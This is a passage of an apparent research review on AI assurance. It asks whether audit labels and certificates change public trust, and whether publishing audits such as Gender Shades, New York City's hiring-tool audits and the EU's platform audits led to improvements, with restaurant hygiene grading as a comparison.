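The assurances didn't clearly change how much people invested either. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified FinBot and €50,000 with the other two, which Tausch and colleagues treat as a strong hint that verification affects behaviour even when it doesn't affect stated trust. The hint seems weak, because people favoured round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000, and a few different choices could therefore move the median a long way. The averages were much closer, at about €51,700 for the plain version and €56,000 for the verified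 one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Verification did make people feel they understood FinBot better. The materials barely explained what a formal proof involves, so that understanding may have been mostly an illusion. Customers who wrongly believe they understand a product may be less likely to ask what its auditors left out.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used different scales, so the table gives each change in trust as a percentage of the scale's range. For example, a one-point rise on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 17%.

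| Experiment | People compared | What the researchers compared | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | The same people before and after learning of a label | +9% |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 | The same people before and after learning of a label | +7% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, smallest experiment | 128 | Simple label or no label | +16% |
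| De Almeida and colleagues, follow-up | 232 | Simple label or no label | +34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, follow-up | 232 | Detailed label or no label | +44% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, largest experiment | 846 | Detailed label or a statement that there was none | +13% |
| Tausch and colleagues | 392 | Certified or verified adviser, or no information | About −3%, not significant |

The figures for de Almeida and colleagues refer to trust in the system's competence. The simple label had twice the effect in the follow-up as in the smallest experiment, although both used the same label and imaginary job application. Both samples came from social media and personal messages, so the difference may be due to who happened to reply. Neither 34% nor 44% is a reliable forecast of how a label would affect trust in a real product.

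Labels may have little effect on systems people already trust. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, mention this "trust tipping point" as a possible reason for the conflicting results. It fits the Swiss survey, where the label had less effect on the low-stakes systems, which people already trusted more. But it doesn't explain why FinBot's certificate didn't raise trust. Without any assurance, FinBot scored just over halfway up its trust scale. The unlabelled systems in the largest experiment by de Almeida and colleagues started at nearly the same point, and there a label did raise trust.

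The researchers' explanation of the label may matter more. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, then asked how much they trusted the system. Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV had checked FinBot's standards and processes, but that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The verified version came with a similar warning about what the proof didn't cover.

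If those warnings cancelled out the effect, the result is encouraging, because it would mean that people pay attention to the limits of an assurance when someone states them plainly. It would also give companies a reason to leave such warnings off their labels. Researchers could easily test this explanation by showing the same certificate with and without the warning, but Tausch and colleagues showed the warning to everyone who saw a certificate.

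Another possibility is that people didn't understand the assurance. In an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants understood seals for formal verification least, although they wanted verification most. Scharowski and colleagues found similar confusion when they interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. One called the criteria "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." Eleven thought the "security" criterion covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction".

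Some interviewees noticed that the label had a bigger omission. It didn't show how often the AI was right, and they worried that people might trust a labelled system blindly. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with a label to one without, but only 55% agreed that the label dealt with their concerns.

A problem with all of these experiments is that the products were imaginary, so no participant stood to lose a job because of MyJob or savings because of FinBot. People might examine a certificate more closely when their own money is at stake, or they might ignore it and ask a friend. For this reason, Tausch and colleagues planned a further experiment with financial incentives.

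The participants also weren't the buyers who matter most for some kinds of AI. A hospital's purchasing team, for example, can read a report, question the auditor and compare several products. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels that summarise a model's accuracy and energy use. Their trust depended mainly on how usable the labels were and whether the issuer was credible, but they disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. The group was small, and five of them had worked with at least one of the researchers, but their disagreement suggests that professionals don't automatically insist on an outside auditor.

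### How conflicts of interest affect trust

No experiment seems to have measured how much trust an AI audit loses when the developer pays for it or can edit the report. The closest evidence is only an analogy, because it concerns economics papers. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of Americans. Participants read a paper's main finding and said how much they believed it. They then learned of one of several possible conflicts of interest, chosen at random, and said how this changed their view.

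Conflicts of interest reduced trust by 28% on average. Trust fell by 37% when the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. If readers of AI audits react in the same way, a small payment from a developer would reduce trust in an auditor almost as much as a large one.

Control over the paper affected trust more than money did. Trust fell by 52% among participants who learned that a company had supplied private data for the research and kept the right to review the results. It rose by 12% when the company had given up that right. A reader who started with 50 points of trust would end with 24 in the first case and 56 in the second.

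If the same holds for AI audits, many readers would discount METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports simply because Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed several of them. METR's report on four developers, none of whom could veto it, might have earned more trust for the same findings. Auditors could test this cheaply by showing people the same report with two different statements about who controlled its contents.

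The fall in trust probably understates how much a conflict matters. Readers who know nothing about an author already suspect that some papers are conflicted, so they trust the paper less than if they knew it had no conflict. Barrios and colleagues account for this by estimating a "conflict-of-interest discount", which compares a conflicted paper with an otherwise identical one that has no conflict. They measure a paper's value by how far it should change a reader's mind. On average, a conflicted paper is worth 39% less, and one based on data whose owner can review the results is worth 58% less.

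By the same logic, undisclosed conflicts hurt honest auditors. Only 2% of the economists in the survey thought their profession disclosed its conflicts properly, so an economist with no conflicts probably gets less credit than they deserve. An AI auditor who takes no money from developers and accepts no limits on publication has good reason to say so near the top of the report.

Readers are right to be suspicious of industry-sponsored studies, at least in medicine. Barrios and colleagues combined earlier reviews and found that these studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor. The difference was much smaller in randomized trials than in observational studies, perhaps because a trial's design leaves researchers fewer choices. AI audits may follow the same pattern, in which case a developer's money would distort a fixed test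 with a preset threshold less than it would distort a general judgement about whether safeguards are adequate.

As in the Swiss survey of AI labels, though, participants gave an opinion, received new information and then said whether it had changed their mind. This design draws attention to the conflict, whereas someone skimming a real report could easily miss a disclosure on the last page.

### Does the finding matter, or only the process?

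Election audits, in which officials check a sample of ballots to confirm that the machines counted them correctly, offer another analogy. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues described such audits to 2,000 Americans, varying features such as who conducted them. How an audit was run affected confidence in the result much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors.

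For elections this is fairly reasonable, because a voter mainly needs to know whether the right person won. A miscount of 12 votes doesn't change the result if a candidate won by 50,000. But an audit run by the winner's cousin would be worrying even if it found no errors.

The same habit would be less sensible with AI. Suppose an independent auditor finds that one medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers and another does so five times. Neither rate may seem large to a patient, but the second chatbot will harm many more people. If patients notice only that a reputable outsider audited both chatbots, both developers gain the same trust, and the developer of the worse chatbot has little reason to improve it.

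Pfeuffer's traffic lights suggest a way to address this, because people did respond to the result when it was shown as a colour. Election audits and fridges are very different, and a coloured grade leaves out nearly everything an auditor would want to explain. But a report that gives its main result in a form readers can compare across products seems more likely to influence their choices than one that only describes a careful process.

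### Whom do Americans trust to judge AI?

If a seal depends on its issuer's reputation, it matters whom the public trusts. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of about 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. In the poll, 30% trusted the US government to judge whether an AI model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic, and the rest gave other answers.

At the time of the poll, Anthropic and the government were disputing the safety of a new model, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, so some respondents may have been taking sides. The result still suggests that a developer's own assurance would not convince many people. Government approval would convince more, but not a majority.

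Many people were also suspicious of the industry's motives. In the same poll, 43% said that the regulations AI companies propose are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said they are mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% said both equally, and a third weren't sure. An audit may therefore do little to increase trust in a developer that helped write the standards for it.

Most Americans want AI to be overseen. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, weighted to represent the country. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10.

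They were much less sure who it should be. When asked whom they would trust to manage and operate such systems, they most often answered "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of control, more than half preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. This question was about running AI rather than auditing it, and someone might want a partnership to operate a model but a fully independent body to inspect it.

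The preference for outside control extends beyond the United States. In a survey experiment in seven countries, people generally preferred public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies, which is consistent with the lower value that people put on self-audits. None of these polls shows that the public would recognise or trust the organisations that audit frontier AI, most of which are small and little known outside the field. A label from such an auditor might have no effect at first, since seals in the experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues worked only for people who trusted the issuer.

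### What happens when people use the system

Most of these experiments measured trust before anyone had used the product. Tausch and colleagues went slightly further by telling half their participants that the adviser had made 10% a year for five years on their imaginary investment, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. These reported returns affected trust far more than certification or verification did, even though the researchers said that market conditions were partly responsible.

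Customers may therefore give more weight to a few good or bad results of their own than to an audit. This is often a mistake, because an auditor who has tested thousands of cases knows much more about the failure rate than any single user. A reckless adviser can make money in a rising market, and a chatbot can answer 50 questions well before it gives dangerous advice.

Certification might also make people lose more trust when a system performs unreliably. The software vendor OwnYourAI says this happens because people expect more of a certified system than an uncertified one. Tausch and colleagues looked for a similar effect after the investment losses and found no clear sign of one, but their participants only read about the losses.

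A backlash would be a useful check on bad certificates, because it would punish companies whose products didn't match their labels. But it would work only for faults that users can see. An applicant whom MyJob wrongly rejected would probably never find out, and neither would a bank customer whose data had leaked. People most need an auditor for hidden faults like these, which also make it hardest for them to tell whether the auditor did a good job.

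### Would people trust the right systems?

A rise in trust is good only if the system deserves it. On a dangerous system, a label that raised trust by 13% of the scale would be harmful. These experiments can't show whether the trust was deserved, because MyJob and FinBot don't exist and so have no error rate to compare with people's ratings.

If a strict auditor and a lax one issue similar labels, most customers will presumably react to both labels the same way. They will then trust the strict auditor's clients too little or the lax auditor's clients too much.

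To find out whether audits improve people's judgement, researchers would need to use real systems whose failure rates they had already measured. They could give some participants an accurate audit report, some only a label and some nothing, then ask them to choose a system for a task with money at stake. They would mainly compare how often each group picked the more reliable system, because average trust might not change if a good report raises trust in some systems and lowers it in others, as it should.

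Such an experiment should include unfavorable reports as well as favorable ones. Apart from Pfeuffer's red and yellow labels, nearly all the AI labels in these experiments indicated a pass. Real findings are often more mixed. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence about automated research was inadequate, but that the risk was very low. It isn't obvious whether someone who read both conclusions would trust Anthropic more or less, or which reaction would be right.

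## Do AI systems improve after audit findings are published?

Researchers can test whether publication makes AI more reliable, and not just more trusted, by measuring how often a real system fails, publishing the result and measuring again. They have rarely done this. The best-known case is still a 2018 audit of face-analysis software, after which the software of the companies named in it improved a great deal. New York City and the European Union have since required some companies to publish audits every year. These laws should have produced far more evidence, but so far researchers have mostly learned how hard it is to tell whether anything changed.

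### The Gender Shades audit

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an uninvited audit of three products that classify people in photographs as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold these products to software developers. The researchers had the same black-box access as any other customer.

Two photo collections commonly used to test facial recognition products contained about 80% and 86% light-skinned faces, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini built a more balanced set from pictures of politicians, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

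Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* gives overall accuracy as 87.9% for IBM, 90% for Face++ and 93.7% for Microsoft, and quotes Buolamwini's remark that the numbers "seem ok". When the researchers split the results by sex and skin type, they found that no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

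*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, May 2017 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
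| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions of their systems, and accuracy improved most for the group with the most errors. Overall errors also fell, so the companies did not achieve this by doing worse on other faces.

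The re-test also showed that IBM had improved less than it reported. IBM had repeated the audit on its new version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the outside researchers found. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software's confidence score was at least 99%. That may be a reasonable way to use the product, but the first audit didn't limit the results this way.

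### How much of this was due to publication?

Nobody randomly assigned companies to the named and unnamed groups, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017. The 2018 figures would be the same whether Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had stayed at about 31% since 2017 or had fallen from 50%. A fall from 50% would mean that Amazon improved by nearly 19 percentage points without being named, slightly more than IBM did.

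The named companies' error rates also differed widely after the audit, so any effect of publicity varied by company. IBM still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women, closer to Kairos's 22.5% than to Microsoft's 1.5%.

IBM gave a different explanation for its gains. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it said it had spent the previous nine months working on a more accurate service with different training data. If so, it had started well before the researchers told it their findings. IBM had an obvious reason to say this, but it could easily be true, because image recognition was improving quickly at the time.

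IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit mattered, at least for those two companies. It is also unlikely that three competitors independently made their biggest gains on the same neglected group within about six months of hearing from the researchers. The audit probably sped up the repairs, though it probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement.

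It is harder to say whether publishing the audit mattered, because all three companies received a private warning and then a public one. No company received only a private warning, knowing that the findings would stay confidential. The findings also received exceptional publicity, appearing in *The New York Times* and later in a documentary, and Buolamwini testified to Congress. An audit posted as a PDF on a company's careers page is unlikely to have the same effect.

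The companies' systems may also have improved on the audit's test more than on the task itself. The companies did not have the researchers' photographs, but the paper described the set well enough for someone to rebuild it, as IBM showed by making its own copy of the audit. Checking for this required testing the systems on different photographs.

### What later tests found

Amazon attacked Raji and Buolamwini's methods after they published its poor score, but it also released an updated product. *Saving Face* (2020), which used a new set of celebrity photographs, found encouraging results for Amazon. On these photographs, the gap between Amazon's error rates for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points for Microsoft and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not named.

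This is arguably better evidence than the first re-test. Amazon did badly before it was named and well afterwards, and Clarifai's result shows that the celebrity pictures weren't too easy. But Amazon is only one company, and it could afford to spend much more on a repair than Clarifai could.

*Saving Face* found that Amazon and Microsoft had smaller gaps in guessing sex, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them, than in the other tasks tested. This suggests that companies may fix only what the auditors measured. People also worry less about software that guesses sex than about software that matches faces, which is more likely to lead to a wrongful arrest by matching a suspect's picture to the wrong person. In 2019, the US government's standards institute tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American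 faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Those tests covered most of the industry, so they don't show how the audited companies in particular performed, but they show that the wider problem persisted after the audits were publicized.

One of the repairs created a problem of consent. IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr under licences allowing reuse. Most of those people had no idea their pictures might be used to train face-recognition software, so they could hardly have agreed to it.

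Some critics did not want face recognition software to improve. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument that police use it disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, so greater accuracy could make an unjust practice more effective. An auditor who measures only error rates would count that improvement as a success. The Gender Shades researchers acknowledged on their website that people could abuse even flawless software.

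Geiger and colleagues also explain why other famous audits were less conclusive. Everyone agrees that mistaking a woman for a man is an error, and none of the three companies audited in Gender Shades disputed its findings. ProPublica's analysis of reoffending scores, by contrast, started an argument about how to define fairness. The company behind ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire in cities, resisted a full audit, and outsiders could not safely test the system by firing guns in the street. Gender Shades was therefore an unusually favourable case, because the test was cheap, the fault was undisputed and the remedy was known.

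Much of the argument also still depends on it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on hiring software, cites it and Raji and Buolamwini's work to show that outside audits "meaningfully change vendor behavior". The paper adds that researchers almost always build such audits by hand and run them once. This is probably the main reason there are so few other before-and-after comparisons to cite.

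### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 should have produced many more published audit results. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have needed an independent audit of the tool every year. They must post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares the rate at which a tool selects people from one group with the rate for the group it selects most often. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women. The impact ratio for women is

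0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60.

For a tool that scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. They must also report ratios by race and by combinations of race and sex.

A ratio of 0.60 is well below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule that pymetrics' software had to meet. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.60, keep using the tool and still comply with the law. A high ratio also doesn't show that a tool selects suitable applicants, since one that picked them by lottery would have ratios close to 1.

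In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined what employers had published. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' work and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers said it didn't. Wright and colleagues use the term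 "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is hiding a bad result.

There are signs that some employers were hiding bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet in a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with low ratios and later took it down without explaining why.

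Employers had a good legal reason not to publish audit results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a single violation lasting a year, while publishing a low ratio could give plaintiffs evidence for a much larger discrimination lawsuit. Their lawyers may well have advised them to risk the fine.

### Did the tools become fairer?

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure can't be compared with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386 to show that tools had become less fair, because an audit can contain many ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. If the nine low ratios had each been in a different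 report, they would have affected nine of the earlier study's 13 distinct reports.

The best way to look for improvement is to follow the same tool at the same employer from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 had a successor in 2024. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they could hardly show a change. The reports generally did not say whether the vendor had updated the tool. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which removed the earlier evidence of how the tool performed.

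Missing data made even a single year's figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the calculation leaves those applicants out. Suppose the tool that selected 30% of men and 18% of women had 100 applicants of each sex, plus 50 who did not state theirs. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 18 of 150 women, and the ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If it selected all 50, it selected 68 of 150 women, and the ratio rises to 1.51. These are extreme cases, but a change from 0.60 one year to 0.75 the next would mean little if each year's calculation left out a fifth of the applicants.

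Some audits had almost no connection with real hiring. Employers without enough data of their own may use "test data", and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the results would look fair whatever the tool did.

### Who checked the audits?

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, which is difficult because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

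DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked what 32 companies had published and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped.

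The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It therefore promised reforms soon after an audit of its own work was published, and no one has shown that the published audits of the tools achieved even that much. These were only promises, but the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for tough enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the priorities of his first ten months. If employers start to expect fines, more of them may publish their audits. The average published ratio could then get worse even if every tool stayed the same, because some of the new results would come from employers that had been hiding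 bad ones.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of the problems with New York's law. It requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services qualify and publishes the list, so a missing report can't mean that a company decided the law didn't apply to it.

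The auditor judges whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor also recommends specific measures. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the platform must then take the steps needed to carry them out. Within one month, the platform must write a follow-up report that sets out what it will do, or explains why it rejects a recommendation and what it will do instead. It publishes the audit report and the follow-up report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential passages, but regulators get the full versions.

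The follow-up report is the most promising part of this system, because it provides a dated record of faults and planned repairs. Suppose an auditor finds that a video platform changes its recommendation algorithm without considering the risks to children. The platform promises to start doing so by March, and the next year's auditor checks whether it did. Anyone can compare the three documents, but at most they would show that the platform had adopted a better procedure. To learn whether children saw less harmful material, someone would have to test the feed before and after the change, perhaps with accounts posing as 13-year-olds.

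Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists audits of Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and five Google services, among others. YouTube's covers the nine months to May 2024, and Pinterest published its report with redactions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the methods auditors used for three of the Act's rules on algorithms in four first-round reports, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. The methods matter because a better opinion the following year would mean little if the auditor had never tested the algorithm. But reports from a single round can't show whether a platform changed afterwards.

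Counting the positive and negative opinions in each round wouldn't show whether the platforms' systems had improved either. A platform could turn a negative opinion into a positive one by fixing a fault, rewriting a policy or finding a more lenient auditor, since platforms choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories once did. A count also gives a missing contact address the same weight as a dangerous algorithm.

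Real improvements may be too small for an audit to detect. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions by a platform to remove posts and finds that 5% were wrong, and the next year another auditor checks 1,000 more and finds 4%. The measured error rate has fallen by a fifth, but chance alone could easily produce a difference this large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 5% to 4%, by the usual statistical standard, the auditors would need to check nearly 7,000 decisions each year. Gender Shades did not have this problem because Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by more than 90%.

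If platforms improve, publication may not be the reason. The Commission reads the unredacted reports and can fine platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, so a platform would have a strong incentive to follow its auditor's advice even if the public never saw it. The pollution regulator in Gujarat got results this way.

### Repairs made before publication

The Gender Shades researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and the press reported the findings in February. IBM released its new version 66 days after getting the paper, in time for Buolamwini to present IBM's updated results alongside the original ones. IBM must therefore have done most of the work before the public knew about the fault. Knowing that publication was coming may have motivated IBM, but the company says it had begun the work long before.

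Most evidence about frontier developers also doesn't show whether publication caused the changes they made. For example, Anthropic changed its training while METR was still reviewing its first risk report, but it might have done so even if METR had not planned to publish anything.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. The publication rule changed where this employer used the tools, which may not be the change legislators wanted. Applicants elsewhere were still assessed with the same tools as before.

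A fairly cheap experiment could separate the effect of a private warning from that of publicity. Researchers could test ten similar products and tell each company what they found. They would publish the results for five of the companies, chosen at random, and keep the other five confidential for six months. Then they would test all ten again with new questions. If both groups had improved equally, the warning would have been enough. Customers of the other five products would not learn about any faults for six months, so the method would suit minor faults better than dangerous ones. With only ten companies, the experiment could also detect only a large effect.

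### Pressure after publication

Microsoft and Face++ are better examples of public pressure. They released their new versions 189 and 190 days after the private warning, when the press had been covering the story for more than four months. Naming competitors together may have helped, since companies don't want to be the last to fix an embarrassing fault. The two releases came a day apart, although that could be a coincidence.

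In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Campaigners had cited the audits, and people who objected to surveillance probably cared more about these decisions than about any improvement in error rates. But the announcements came two years after Gender Shades and followed huge protests against racism in the United States, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

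Naming developers in public does not always lead them to improve. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers by name every year, but the average score fell in 2025, perhaps partly because the criteria changed. Still, low scores evidently didn't embarrass developers enough to make sure they did better the next time. Low transparency scores are also much less likely to make headlines than software that fails to recognise women.

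New York's law put little public or legal pressure on employers in its first two years. Reporters and campaigners had no central register to consult, and as of 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had taken action against an employer. Illinois at least requires developers to send their audit reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue.

### Did customers switch?

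New York's legislators hoped that applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools. But when the students couldn't find an audit report, they clicked through an average of 19 pages before giving up. None of the reports that Wright and colleagues examined explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports, which worked on the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

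Applicants would have trouble acting on the information anyway. Few people can afford to turn down a job because of an impact ratio. Those who would prefer that a person read their application also have nothing to compare the ratio with, because no law requires employers to disclose how biased their human recruiters are.

Employers are more plausible customers, because most lease their tools and could switch vendors. They also have a reason to care about the results, since the law requires them, not the vendor, to publish the figures. But the law lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, possibly including little or none of its own. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others that used HireVue's tools. An employer that sets a higher cut-off score than those companies could get quite different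 ratios from the same software, so the published figures are a poor guide to which tool would be fairest to an employer's own applicants.

Face analysis would be a better market in which to look for customers switching products. The customers were software developers, who could understand an error rate and replace one company's product with another's fairly easily. If publishing audit findings led them to switch, Microsoft should have gained business from IBM after August 2018, when its product was making far fewer mistakes than IBM's. Checking this would require the companies' usage records and a way to account for price differences.

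## What happened when other industries published inspection results?

Researchers studying older industries have had the kind of records that are missing for face analysis, including restaurants' tax payments and the hospital records of millions of patients. They found that publishing results can change how customers and companies behave, but that these changes sometimes harmed the people whom publishing was supposed to protect.

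### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, or the numerical score if it was below 70. Inspectors had already been checking these kitchens for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. Los Angeles is therefore a much better test of publication than the Gujarat experiment, in which the reports went only to the plants and the regulator.

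*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) covers 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Where restaurants had to display their hygiene grade cards, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. In cities that had not yet adopted the county's rule, display was voluntary and scores rose by 3.3 points, though owners may have expected it to become compulsory soon.

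Customers responded too. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones. For an average restaurant, the increase that came with an A was nearly $15,000 a year.

The format of the information also seems to matter. When the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores in San Francisco, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

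The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Higher grades don't prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a B could cost an owner money. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, and found that the grade cards had cut them by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's finding in 61% of the debates that later researchers identified.

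### Did fewer people get food poisoning?

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. Their second comparison was with other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, which cleaner restaurants shouldn't affect. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) redid the analysis with hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella case reports going back to 1964.

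The longer records show a salmonella epidemic in Southern California that peaked around 1994, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced the cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. Northern California had escaped the epidemic, so including it in the comparison made the fall in Los Angeles look exceptional. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, they found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

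They also corrected the model, which had let food-borne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends in Los Angeles but assumed that both followed the same trend everywhere else. The table shows why this matters. Its figures are changes in the logarithm of hospital admissions after the cards arrived, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

| Illness | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
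|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The effect of the cards is the first difference minus the second, which is almost zero. The original model would replace both figures for the rest of Southern California with their average, −0.05. The calculation then becomes

(−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27,

an apparent fall in food-borne illness of nearly a quarter.

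With the rest of California as the comparison group, the correction alone cuts the estimated effect by more than a third but leaves it statistically significant. The effect became too small to distinguish from chance once Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, another very common cause of food poisoning.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, agreed that Los Angeles did no better than the rest of Southern California, but suggested that its grade cards might have improved hygiene across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. The supposed effect appears throughout Southern California in the first three months of 1998, when most restaurants in Los Angeles did not yet have a card. The epidemic seems a much better explanation.

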